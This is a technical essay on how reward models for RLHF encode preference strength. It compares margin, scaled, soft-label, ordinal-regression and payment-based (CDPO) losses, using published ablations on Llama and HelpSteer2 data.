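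Some developers use the same margin for every pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a required minimum gap among the remedies for the weaknesses of the Bradley-Terry loss. A constant margin carries no information about how strong each preference is, but it changes the relative sizes of the reward gaps. The gap at 99% agreement is about 11 times the gap at 60% without a margin, and about 8 times with a constant margin of 1.

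### A minimum lead without a maximum

In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) interpret the margin loss in terms of probability. If a rater's impression of each answer contains Gumbel noise, as in the usual derivation of the Bradley-Terry model, then σ(g − m) is the probability that A seems better than B by more than m.

On this reading, "slightly better" means "better by at least 1". But a rater who says "slightly better" also means that the answer is not much better, and the loss doesn't represent this. It keeps falling however large the gap becomes. The loss also isn't a coherent model of grading, because a gap of at least 3 is also a gap of at least 1. For two equally good answers, the probabilities of the four grades in both directions therefore add up to 1.87 instead of 1. This supports the objection in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad,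 Zhou and colleagues, 2026) that margins come with no model of how people assign grades.

The missing upper limit may explain why, when Touvron and colleagues added a margin, their reward scores moved toward the extremes and split into two clumps, more clearly with the large margin. They warned that reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual choice in RLHF, can be sensitive to such a shift, and recommended more work on calibration. Meta whitened its scores (rescaled them within each batch) before policy training, which undoes a uniform stretch but not a split into two clumps.

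### The 2023 ablation

Meta trained its helpfulness reward model with each margin and without one, and measured how often it scored the chosen answer higher on held-out comparisons. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better/unsure | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
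| Large (3, 2, 1, 0) | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The small margin improved accuracy in every category. The large margin improved it slightly more on clear preferences but lowered it to just below the baseline on near-ties. Touvron and colleagues considered accuracy on clear preferences the most important for the chat model, which is reasonable, since mistakes on those pairs presumably do the most harm.

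These differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch. Even on a test set of 14,000 comparisons, an accuracy near 63% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is nearly as large as the gain from the small margin. Testing all three models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but results also vary randomly between training runs.

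Even if the gains are real, they don't show that the model learned how strong preferences are. The margin gives pairs with strong preferences more influence on training, so one would expect the model to rank those pairs better and near-ties worse, whether or not the gaps between its scores reflected preference strength any better.

The four accuracies in the baseline row give a rough check on the even spacing of the margins. Their log-odds are 1.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, so the step up to "significantly better" is about twice the step below it. The accuracies depend on both the raters' agreement and the network's own errors, but they suggest that the gap between the top grade and the next is larger than even spacing implies.

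### Why Llama 3 could do without it

Meta removed the margin from its Llama 3 reward model because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished as the amount of data grew. With more comparisons, a network can estimate choice frequencies better, so extra information about each pair improves its accuracy less. But more comparisons only bring the reward gaps closer to the log-odds of the choices, whether or not those log-odds reflect how strong the preferences are.

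By Llama 3, Meta also had less need for accurate gaps between reward scores. For Llama 2, it had eventually used PPO, where the size of a reward affects the update. For Llama 3, it used the reward model mainly to pick the best of several candidate answers to each prompt, typically 10 to 30, and that choice depends only on how the answers rank. It then used DPO to train the policy directly on comparisons.

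Annotators for Llama 3 still marked four levels of preference strength. Meta trained on the pairs in the top two levels, "significantly better" and "better", and discarded the rest. This is also a crude scale, since it gives the top two levels equal weight and the weaker levels zero weight.

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* tests this kind of filtering using DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model and a benchmark that scores answers out of 10. On pairs rated by GPT-4, dropping those with small rating differences lowered the score from 7.40 to at most 7.07. On pairs labeled by Reddit votes, filtering raised the score from 6.49 to as much as 7.08. The weak pairs were evidently useful in the GPT-4 data and mostly noise in the Reddit data.

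### Margins without strength labels

Most preference datasets contain no grades, so several researchers have tried to get the margin from somewhere else.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same choices in different random orders. They averaged the score gap between the two responses in each pair across the ten models, and used the result as both a measure of preference strength and a margin. A refusal to give out a singer's home address scored 9.2 higher than the alternative, while two nearly identical questions about a running routine differed by 0.003. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, contrary to the label they had been trained on.

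These strength values come entirely from the original choices, and they seem to reflect whether a label is right more than how much the difference matters. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest values, 54% of pairs with values near zero, and 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest. A pair that differs only by a glaring typo would presumably score high, even if the typo matters little.

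In ideal conditions, such a margin adds nothing. Suppose the ten models score A higher than B by μ. Comparisons where the annotator chose A get the margin μ, and those where the annotator chose B get −μ. Both losses then depend only on g − μ, and the expected loss is lowest when g = μ + log(p/(1 − p)). If the ten models have learned the log-odds, the margin exactly doubles the gap on every pair, which a developer can undo by doubling β.

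Wang and colleagues found that the margin improved reward model performance, so the benefit must come from its effect on training with limited and noisy data. The margin did not stabilize policy training, however. When they ran PPO without a KL penalty, the policies trained on the standard and the margin reward models both drifted away rapidly late in training. The drift was steady only when they also flipped or softened the suspicious labels. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) likewise sets margins from a reward model's confidence, to avoid the expense of human grading.

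Amini and colleagues move the margin into DPO and call it an offset. In experiments on sentiment and toxicity, they take the strength of each preference from an automatic classifier's scores. In an experiment on summaries, they take it from people's ratings of each summary's quality on a seven-point scale. The offset is the logarithm of the difference between the two scores, so differences of 1, 2 and 6 points become offsets of 0, 0.7 and 1.8.

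Using that logarithm is an assumption about preference strength, and the evidence for it comes from training results. On the sentiment task, models with the logarithm reached a score of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while models using the raw difference needed a divergence of about 1. The evidence from human ratings is weaker. With GPT-4 as judge and 100 test prompts, the offset version beat plain DPO in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57% of cases at five sampling temperatures, and only the 62% result clearly differs from chance.

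*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* replaces the minimum reward gap with a target gap. If two answers differ by m in quality, the model should predict the better one with probability σ(γm), where γ is a constant the researchers tuned for accuracy on validation data. The loss is lowest when the reward gap is exactly γm, so it penalizes gaps that are too large as well as too small. This method comes closest of those here to preserving ratios, since quality differences of 9 and 3 produce target gaps in the ratio of 3 to 1. But the ratios are only as reliable as the quality scores, which are either GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 10 or the net votes on Reddit comments. A difference of ten votes probably means less in a busy discussion than in a quiet one.

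*Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, by Hong, Li and colleagues, gives each pair its own scale τ, which training adjusts between a lower and an upper limit without any outside signal. The reward gap that minimizes the loss is τ times the log-odds of the preference. τ goes to its upper limit when people mostly agree and to its lower limit when they are divided. With limits of 0.1 and 5 and one of the settings the paper plots, the switch comes at about 80% agreement, so the gap is 0.11 at 75% agreement and 11 at 90%. From the same choices, the plain Bradley-Terry model makes the preference at 90% twice as strong as the one at 75%, while this loss makes it 100 times as strong.

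Some evidence suggests that τ tracks preference strength on average. It rose with raters' stated confidence in a dataset of summaries and with the true difference in reward in a simulated robot task.

Researchers have continued to propose margins since 2025, deriving them in different ways. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. In *ReNCE* (2026), a method for training models to reason, the margin is the difference between the best reward in a group of answers and the reward of a given answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests a loss with "margins" of 10, 3 and 1, taken from a project that had GPT-4o grade the pairs, but it multiplies the loss by these numbers instead of subtracting them from the reward gap. Meta's large margins for the top three grades were 3, 2 and 1. Neither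 paper shows which spacing better matches the strength of people's preferences.

### Testing the size of the gap

Developers usually judge these methods by accuracy, which depends only on the sign of each gap. Touvron and colleagues treated accuracy as one of the most important proxies for the quality of the final chat model, and expected higher accuracy to improve that model directly.

In robot experiments, Hong and colleagues trained reward models with the standard loss and selected them either by accuracy or by the performance of the resulting policy. On a hopping task, the most accurate reward model was right on 93.2% of comparisons, and its policy scored 745. The reward model behind the best policy was right on only 92.1%, but that policy scored 1,325. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked a much worse policy. Gap sizes may not account for the whole difference, because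 choosing by performance always finds a policy at least as good, and the settings for policy training also differed.

Calibration is a better test because it compares the predicted probabilities with how often the model is right. Margin matching cut the average calibration error of a model trained with DPO from about 0.20 to 0.10. But calibration only measures whether the reward gaps match how often people agree.

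A more direct test is whether the reward gaps predict the grades that raters gave. Touvron and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing their final reward models' scores with people's seven-point quality ratings. Average reward rose with the rating, but they did not report the same comparison for a model trained without the margin. On graded data from Nvidia, Afsharrad and colleagues used the reward gaps of a margin-trained model to predict the exact grade on a seven-point scale, and were right for only 16% of held-out pairs.

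## Graded labels in HelpSteer2 and the losses that use them

Nvidia's public dataset HelpSteer2 includes graded comparisons, which researchers can use to test several ways of using preference strength on the same pairs of responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that the contractor Scale AI collected the comparisons from three to five annotators per task. Each annotator saw a prompt and two responses, rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, and then compared the two on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero because Nvidia wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of staying neutral. Annotators could avoid choosing only by marking both responses as invalid.

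### What "much better" meant

Nvidia's guidelines defined the grades mostly by the kind of fault. "Slightly better" applied when the responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, but differed in taste or in minor points of clarity or formatting. "Much better" applied when only one response was correct, or only one followed all the instructions. In one example of "much better", the prompt asked for a list marked with lower-case letters, and the losing response used capitals and got some facts about respiration wrong.

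Definitions like these probably help annotators agree, but they limit how well a grade can measure strength. A wrong drug dose and a wrong quiz answer both get a 3. In the running example, the medical improvement would get a 3 and the stylistic one a 1, so a true ratio of 10 to 1 becomes 3 to 1, as it did with Meta's large margin. If the style prompt had asked for a particular format and only one answer complied, both improvements would get a 3.

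Annotators still often disagreed. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raw grades scored 0.489, which is usually considered moderate.

The final grades correlate at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. The same people gave both judgments, one right after the other, so the ratings don't independently confirm the grades. Comparisons seem to pick up differences too small for a five-point rating. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

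### What the filter removed

Nvidia reduced the annotations for each task to a single label by averaging the three that were closest together and rounding the result to a whole number. It dropped the 10% of tasks whose three closest annotations were still more than two points apart. Of the rest, it dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Kappa rose to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the last.

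Keeping the three most similar annotations and discarding the tasks where they still differ both raise agreement, however people made their judgments. The raw figure of 0.489 is therefore a better guide to how consistently people judge preference strength than the final figure, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of reliable data.

The rules also ensure that all the annotations Nvidia kept for a surviving pair favor the same response, though the paper doesn't mention this. Because the scale has no zero, three annotations within two points of each other can favor different responses only if each is −1 or 1. Any such mixture averages to −1/3 or 1/3, which rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped. The filter therefore removes the mixed choices within a pair that would indicate a weak preference under the Bradley-Terry model.

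Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer answers with bullet points, and three annotators judge each pair. All three favor the bullet points in 21.6% of pairs, all three oppose them in 6.4%, and Nvidia's rules discard the other 72%. Bullet points are favored in 77% of the pairs that remain, so a plain Bradley-Terry model would learn a reward gap of 1.2 instead of the 0.4 it would learn from individual votes. The gap triples whatever share of annotators prefers bullet points, because it equals the log of the odds that they are favored, and keeping only unanimous pairs cubes those odds.

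If every gap tripled, a developer could compensate by changing β, but how much the filter exaggerates a preference depends on how many people labeled the pair. When five people annotate the same kind of pair, at least three always agree, so the filter keeps the pair and follows the majority. Bullet points then win 68% of the time, and the gap is 0.8.

The roughly 2,000 pairs with a zero average were the best evidence that some reward gaps should be close to zero, but there is still a good case for dropping them if the aim is to predict which answer wins. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, sorted Anthropic's comparisons by the ten-model average gap described earlier and trained a new model on each tenth. The third and fourth tenths from the bottom had average gaps near zero, and models trained on them alone were correct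 about 50% of the time. The model trained on the tenth with the largest gaps wasn't the best either, and it showed signs of overfitting.

Nvidia's tests also favor strict filtering. When it put back the tasks with widely spread annotations, its scaled model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Using all the annotations instead of the three closest to each other lowered it to 92.3. Nvidia did not report a test that restored the zero-average pairs, and RewardBench could not have shown whether those pairs improve the sizes of the reward gaps.

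### Four losses on the same data

Nvidia used the data to compare four ways of training a reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Two were the plain Bradley-Terry loss and Meta's margin loss, with margins of 1, 2 and 3. The third was a new loss, scaled Bradley-Terry, in which the grade m multiplies the loss instead of entering the reward gap:

loss = −m · log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The fourth method, regression, ignores the comparisons and trains the model to predict each response's helpfulness rating, by minimizing the squared error. Nvidia also tried the three Bradley-Terry losses on a model that had already been through this regression. The overall RewardBench scores were:

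| Loss | Trained from scratch | Trained after regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | n/a |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of preferences. The scaled loss scores slightly higher than the other Bradley-Terry losses in both columns, but with 2,985 comparisons in the benchmark, sampling error alone is about half a point. Nvidia also tried three learning rates and up to four checkpoints for each model and reported the combination with the best RewardBench score, so every reported score partly reflects luck. Some differences within categories are larger than the differences in the averages. When trained from scratch, the margin model scored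 4.1 points higher than the plain one on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning.

The advantage largely disappears when the same losses train a policy through DPO. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of almost 3 points. The source of the labels mattered more, since plain DPO scored only 47.7 when Nvidia built its pairs from differences in helpfulness ratings instead of direct comparisons.

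Regression makes the most explicit assumption about preference strength. It treats a step from 0 to 1 in helpfulness as equal to a step from 3 to 4, and a point as worth the same on every prompt. The reward gap between two answers can't be much larger than 4, whether the worse one is merely useless or recommends a lethal dose. However, each score has a meaning even without a comparison, since 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful.

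After Bradley-Terry training, the scores no longer have that meaning. Nvidia's best reward model began as the regression model, with scores from about 0 to 4, and ended with scores between −33.5 and 2.7 on RewardBench. Part of this range may come from a final step called ExPO, which moves a model's weights further in the direction that training moved them. Nvidia moved them 1.52 times as far as training had, because that factor gave the highest benchmark score (94.1). ExPO can also change the sizes of the reward gaps, and nobody checked those against the annotators' grades.

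### Scaling turns grades into votes

As Wang and colleagues note, multiplying a pair's loss by 3 is like putting the pair into the dataset three times. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer A and give it grade a, while the rest prefer B and give it grade b. If g is the reward gap between A and B, the average scaled loss is

−p·a·log σ(g) − (1 − p)·b·log σ(−g)

This is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for an election in which A has p·a votes and B has (1 − p)·b, so it is lowest at

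g = log(p / (1 − p)) + log(a / b)

Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer A (grade 1) and 40% find B much better (grade 3). The plain loss ignores the grades and gives A a lead of 0.41. The margin loss gives A almost the same lead, 0.40. The scaled loss multiplies each share by its grade, so A gets a weight of 0.6 and B gets 1.2, which puts B ahead by 0.69. In general, the scaled loss favors the answer with the larger total of grades. This assumes that one "much better" counts exactly as much as three "slightly betters", and that a grade means the same thing from every annotator. An annotator who often gives 3s therefore has more influence than one who rarely does.

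Within a pair, Nvidia's filter prevents a minority with strong preferences from outweighing a majority with weak ones. If three annotators mark A slightly better and two mark B much better, the filter keeps the three closest annotations, which all favor A, so the label becomes "A is slightly better" with a weight of 1. Averaging all five would have favored B. Scaling can still matter across pairs that the network treats as alike, for example when shorter responses are usually rated slightly worse but sometimes much better.

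When both sides give the same grade, a and b cancel. In the running example, suppose 99% of raters choose the better answer on both prompts, and everyone grades the difference 3 on the medical prompt and 1 on the style prompt. The best reward gap is then 4.6 on both, the same as with no grades, whereas the large margin gave 7.6 and 5.6. Strongly graded pairs still get larger updates, so grades can affect the gaps if training stops before the gaps reach their best values. Nvidia made only one pass through the comparisons, so its scaled model may well have larger gaps on strongly graded pairs.

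Training follows the slope of a loss, not its value. If the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher and the annotators graded it much better, the margin loss and the scaled loss have nearly equal slopes, and both push the model to widen the gap. Wang and colleagues instead explain the advantage of scaling by comparing the values of the losses, which are 2.13 for the margin loss and 0.94 for the scaled loss in this example. They argue that a loss as high as 2.13 on a correct prediction could drive the model away from it. The table shows the slopes of both losses for a pair with grade 3.

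| Current lead of the chosen response | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The scaled loss pushes hardest on strong preferences that the model ranks backwards and has little effect on a pair once the order is right. The margin loss keeps widening the gap between responses that are already in the right order. The scaled loss therefore suits a benchmark that scores only the order.

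Wang and colleagues point out that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, so weighting by grade also reduces the influence of wrong labels. This would raise accuracy, as would accounting for how much people care, and the experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from each.

### Grades as probabilities

Soft labels turn each grade into a probability that the chosen response is better, and train the model to predict that probability. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute this version to Apple's 2024 report on its foundation models, and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as an example for four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". If the target is q, the loss is

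−q·log σ(g) − (1 − q)·log σ(−g)

The loss is lowest at g = log(q/(1 − q)), so the four grades correspond to reward gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. As in margin matching, the loss also rises when a gap is too large. The strongest grade's gap is 4.8 times the weakest's, but raising its target probability from 0.95 to 0.99 would make it 7.4 times. A developer could easily choose between two such similar probabilities without realizing that the choice encodes an assumption about preference strength.

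For the 60% who slightly prefer A and the 40% who find B much better, the average target for A is 0.47, so B's reward is 0.12 higher. In the running example, with 99% agreement on both prompts, soft labels of 0.95 and 0.75 give reward gaps of 2.8 and 1.1. Their ratio of 2.6 is far from 10, but closer than the 1.4 from the large margin or the 1 from the scaled loss.

The target probabilities can also come from reward models instead of people's grades. One method in the study that sorted Anthropic's comparisons sets the target to σ(μ), where μ is the average gap across the study's ten reward models. The new model's loss is then lowest when its gap is exactly μ, so it learns to copy that average, including any error the ten models share about the strength of a preference.

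### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Margins, weights and soft labels all require a developer to decide in advance what each grade is worth. Afsharrad and colleagues estimate this from the data instead, with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Suppose an annotator's impression of the difference between two responses is the true reward gap s plus some logistic noise. Six thresholds cut the number line into seven intervals, one for each grade from −3 to 3, including 0 for responses that are about equal. The annotator reports the grade of the interval where the impression falls, so

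P(grade) = σ(upper − s) − σ(lower − s)

where lower and upper are the two ends of that grade's interval. For the outermost grades, one end is infinite. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and training adjusts the thresholds together with the network. In the symmetric version, which usually worked best, the thresholds for preferring B mirror those for preferring A, leaving three numbers to learn.

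Suppose the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If s is 2, the model predicts "much better" with probability 0.27, "better" with 0.35, "slightly better" with 0.20 and "about equal" with 0.11. The grades that favor the other response get the remaining 0.08. Apart from rounding, these probabilities add up to 1, unlike those that the margin loss implies. With the same thresholds, B leads by 0.5 in the 60% and 40% example.

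Ordinal regression still measures strength in units of annotator noise, and like Meta's margins it gives a grade the same meaning on every prompt. *ResponseRank*, by contrast, is designed for signals of strength that are valid only locally, such as within one domain. Ordinal regression also sets no upper limit on the top grade, so "much better" means only that the gap is probably above the last threshold. If a lethal dose and a wrong list marker both get a 3, ordinal regression can't determine from the grades which matters more.

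Afsharrad and colleagues prove that when the thresholds are learned and every training pair falls inside its correct interval, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so no best solution exists. A Bradley-Terry model that ranks every pair correctly also has no best solution. In a run without any correction, the thresholds kept growing. The researchers therefore added a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss, and found that values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best, depending on the model and the dataset.

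This penalty sets the size of the rewards. Because it is squared, it acts most strongly on the largest threshold, the one that separates "better" from "much better", rather than shrinking everything in proportion, which would be harmless. The learned spacing of the grades can therefore depend on λ as well as on the annotators' judgments.

### A mixed set of benchmark results

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller language models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. These are the average RewardBench scores for the symmetric version and three simpler losses, in percent:

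| Model and dataset | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Ordinal regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

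Ordinal regression scores highest in three of the six rows and has the best average, about 2 points above the scaled loss. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, it scores highest in four of six. The ranking of the simpler losses is unstable, since the scaled loss beats the margin loss in five rows on the first benchmark but in only two on RM-Bench. Each result comes from a single random seed, and the variation from row to row is often larger than the differences between the averages.

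In a robustness test, the researchers moved every training label up or down by one grade at random, except where that would have taken it off the scale. The model trained on these labels averaged 84.6 on RewardBench, against 84.3 with the original labels. The researchers interpret this as a strength of the method. The model also predicted the grades of unaltered validation pairs about as well as before, probably because equal numbers of upward and downward errors cancel out. But if a benchmark score barely changes when nearly all the training grades are wrong, a high score is poor evidence that a model has learned how strong preferences are.

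### Smaller errors, or a smaller unit?

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the mistakes of a plain Bradley-Terry model and an ordinal one, both trained from Llama on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs in the wrong order, and the ordinal model ranked 282 wrongly. In those pairs, the Bradley-Terry model scored the wrong answer higher by 3.83 on average and by about 20 at most, compared with 0.50 and about 2.5 for the ordinal model. They conclude that the ordinal model's remaining mistakes are low-confidence ones on ambiguous pairs.

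The number of errors doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, but the average lead does. The researchers calculated the lead from raw scores without putting the two models on a common scale. A threshold penalty keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, but the plain model had no such penalty. Multiplying all the plain model's rewards by 0.13 would reduce its average lead to 0.50 without correcting any errors. Comparing the severity of errors would require dividing each model's average lead by its typical score gap on pairs it ranks correctly, which the paper doesn't report.

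If both models' gaps are read as log-odds, the plain model's lead of 3.83 for the wrong answer means 98% confidence in that answer, and the ordinal model's lead of 0.50 means 62%. On that reading, the plain model is badly overconfident. But a developer could correct much of this by shrinking its rewards or raising β, so the overconfidence doesn't show that the ratios between the ordinal model's gaps are better.

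Predicting the annotators' grades is the more relevant test. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The paper's main text reports higher validation figures, about 55% and 85%, but those come from HelpSteer3.

A sensible baseline is to answer "about equal" every time. The researchers used 9,125 pairs, which matches the size of the dataset before Nvidia dropped the pairs that averaged zero. In that dataset, 22% of pairs averaged zero and 33% were one grade away. If the test pairs are similar, this baseline would be exactly right on 22% of them and within one grade on 55%. The ordinal model has learned a little about preference strength beyond this baseline.

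Reward models trained with the simpler losses did worse than this baseline. Afsharrad and colleagues froze each model, then fitted thresholds to its reward gaps. Exact accuracy was 16% for the margin, as already mentioned, 12.9% for soft labels and 10.9% for scaling. They conclude that the thresholds and the rewards have to be learned together. However, they fitted the thresholds to pairs that the reward models had already trained on five times, where the gaps are probably larger than on new pairs. On these training pairs, the margin model's exact accuracy was 29.2%. Fitting the thresholds to new pairs would be a fairer test and might raise these models' accuracies somewhat.

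### Grading the answers instead of the pairs

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* grades individual responses as good, normal or bad. Its reward model assigns each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9. The quality labels steer bad responses toward scores of 1 to 3, normal ones toward 4 to 6 and good ones toward 7 to 9. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. A spread-out distribution can represent disagreement among annotators about a response. But the reward is the average score, so two responses with the same average get the same reward even if annotators agree about one and disagree about the other.

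The paper's comparison model uses the scaled loss with the steep weights mentioned earlier: 10 if one response is good and the other bad, 3 if their labels are adjacent, and 1 if they are the same. If the 40% who find B much better had 10 votes each instead of 3, B's lead in the earlier example would grow from 0.69 to 1.9. On a role-play benchmark, these weights raised the overall score from 63.5 to 64.2, and the full probabilistic method with quality labels reached 65.4. With general-purpose comparisons added to the training data, the three scores rose to 66.3, 67.9 and 70.2.

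The paper also tested an uneven spacing for its own method, with bad responses at 0 to 3, normal ones at 4 and 5, and good ones at 6 to 9. It averaged 73.8 over four benchmarks, compared with 73.9 for the even spacing. The exact boundaries hardly matter for accuracy, which makes the method easy to use but also means that accuracy gives no reason to believe one spacing over the other.

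## Asking people what an improvement is worth to them

A rater can pick the better of two responses, or grade it "much better", without weighing an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another. Whitfill and Slocum argue that no processing of plain comparisons can make up for this, and that developers should ask people how much money each improvement is worth to them.

### Two people who agree on every comparison

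The main theorem shows that however many comparisons a developer has between answers to the same prompt, no algorithm that uses only those comparisons can pick the best available model for every person who might have made them.

The proof needs only two prompts, one medical and one about style. Suppose the developer must choose between model 1, which gives the good answer only on the medical prompt, and model 2, which gives it only on the style prompt. Ana values the medical improvement at 10 and the style improvement at 1. Ben, a copy editor who never asks about drugs, values them at 1 and 10. Both prefer the good answer on each prompt, so their comparisons are identical, however many the developer collects. An algorithm given the same data returns the same model. If that is model 1, Ben gets an improvement worth 1 to him when he could have had one worth 10, and if it is model 2, the same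 happens to Ana.

The theorem assumes that people never make mistakes. If Ana and Ben sometimes picked the wrong answer, and did so less often when they cared more, their choice frequencies would differ and an algorithm could tell them apart. A defender of the Bradley-Terry model can therefore accept the theorem and still claim that choice frequencies show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. That claim fails when a difference is easy to see but matters little, as with the typo. However, it is an empirical claim, which the theorem doesn't address.

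The proof also doesn't fully support the paper's subtitle, *Why Alignment Needs Cardinal Human Feedback*. Ana could settle the matter by saying which of the two models she prefers, which is purely ordinal feedback. But Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeler might need weeks to decide between two real models.

The theorem also doesn't show how much a developer typically loses by relying on comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes related research on training one model for many people. Comparisons can't identify exactly which response has the highest average value there either, but a policy may still come close. Researchers calculate the most that the policy can lose, which they call distortion.

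### The payment question

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers to build their dataset, CardinalPrefs. Some were undergraduates and others were freelancers who had labeled for language models before. The conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from a public Anthropic dataset. For each pair of responses, the labeler put the better one on top and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. Above that price, they should prefer to keep the money and accept the worse response.

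The team collected over 25,000 of these judgments. Labelers said informally that adding an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing. Some values are in money and others are relative to a reference improvement set to 1, because the researchers tried both methods and kept both kinds of values.

To check whether the amounts make sense, the paper shows one value drawn at random from the high end of the data and one from the low end. A labeler gave 6.34 to a list of common data structures when the alternative was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and 0.13 to a somewhat more formal explanation of "nuclear family". The ratio is about 49 to 1, far more than four grades could express. But the error message is both obviously worse and much worse, so the example can't show that labelers distinguish how obvious a difference is from how much it matters. A pair that differed by one glaring typo would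 be a better test, because the difference would be obvious but small.

### Training on amounts

Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error. If w is the stated payment, the loss for a pair is

(r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − w)²

The loss is lowest when the reward gap equals w, the amount a person would pay to get the better answer instead of the other. A gap that is too large raises the loss as much as one that is too small by the same amount. When people disagree, the best gap is the average payment, counting payments for the other answer as negative. If 60% of people would pay 1 for A and 40% would pay 3 for B, B's reward should be 0.6 higher than A's.

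In the running example, payments of 10 and 1 give gaps of 10 and 1, as intended. If 1% of people preferred the worse answer on each prompt and would pay the same amounts for it, both gaps would shrink by 2% and their ratio would stay at 10. None of the losses in the earlier sections recovered that ratio from choices or grades.

A developer can also skip the reward model, as in DPO, by writing each reward as β·log(π/π0), since the constant for each prompt cancels. This turns the squared error into cardinal direct preference optimization, or CDPO, which minimizes

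(β·log(π(better)/π0(better)) − β·log(π(worse)/π0(worse)) − w)²

At the start of training π equals π0, so both logarithms are zero and the gradient weight on each pair is proportional to w. A 10-dollar improvement gets ten times the weight of a 1-dollar improvement, whereas ordinary DPO starts with the same weight on every pair. This makes CDPO sensitive to errors in the amounts. A labeler who types 100 instead of 10 makes that pair ten times as influential, and CardinalPrefs has only one labeler per training pair, so there is no second label to reveal the mistake. The regression comes from an earlier method, REBEL, which took its amounts from a reward model instead of from people.

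Whitfill and Slocum prove that if payments are accurate and cover every prompt and pair of responses, training on them finds the most preferred model available.

### Models that differ on three prompts

Their first experiment tests the choice the theorem is about. Labelers saw two models that differed on only three prompts. They compared the responses to each prompt, stated their payments, and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO each trained a single number, the weight on one model in a mixture of the two. The researchers counted a method as right if it put more weight on the model the labeler preferred.

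If each model gives a single answer to each prompt, DPO favors the model that wins on more prompts, and CDPO favors the one with the larger total payment. Suppose a labeler would pay 5 for the first model's answer to one prompt, and 1 for the second model's answer to each of two others. DPO would favor the second model, which wins two prompts to one, while CDPO would favor the first, which has a total of 5 against 2.

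CDPO chose the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%, a difference of 7.0 points with a standard error of 1.4. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. The scoring counted ties as correct for both, and the reported percentages imply that 12 of the 48 were ties. In the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

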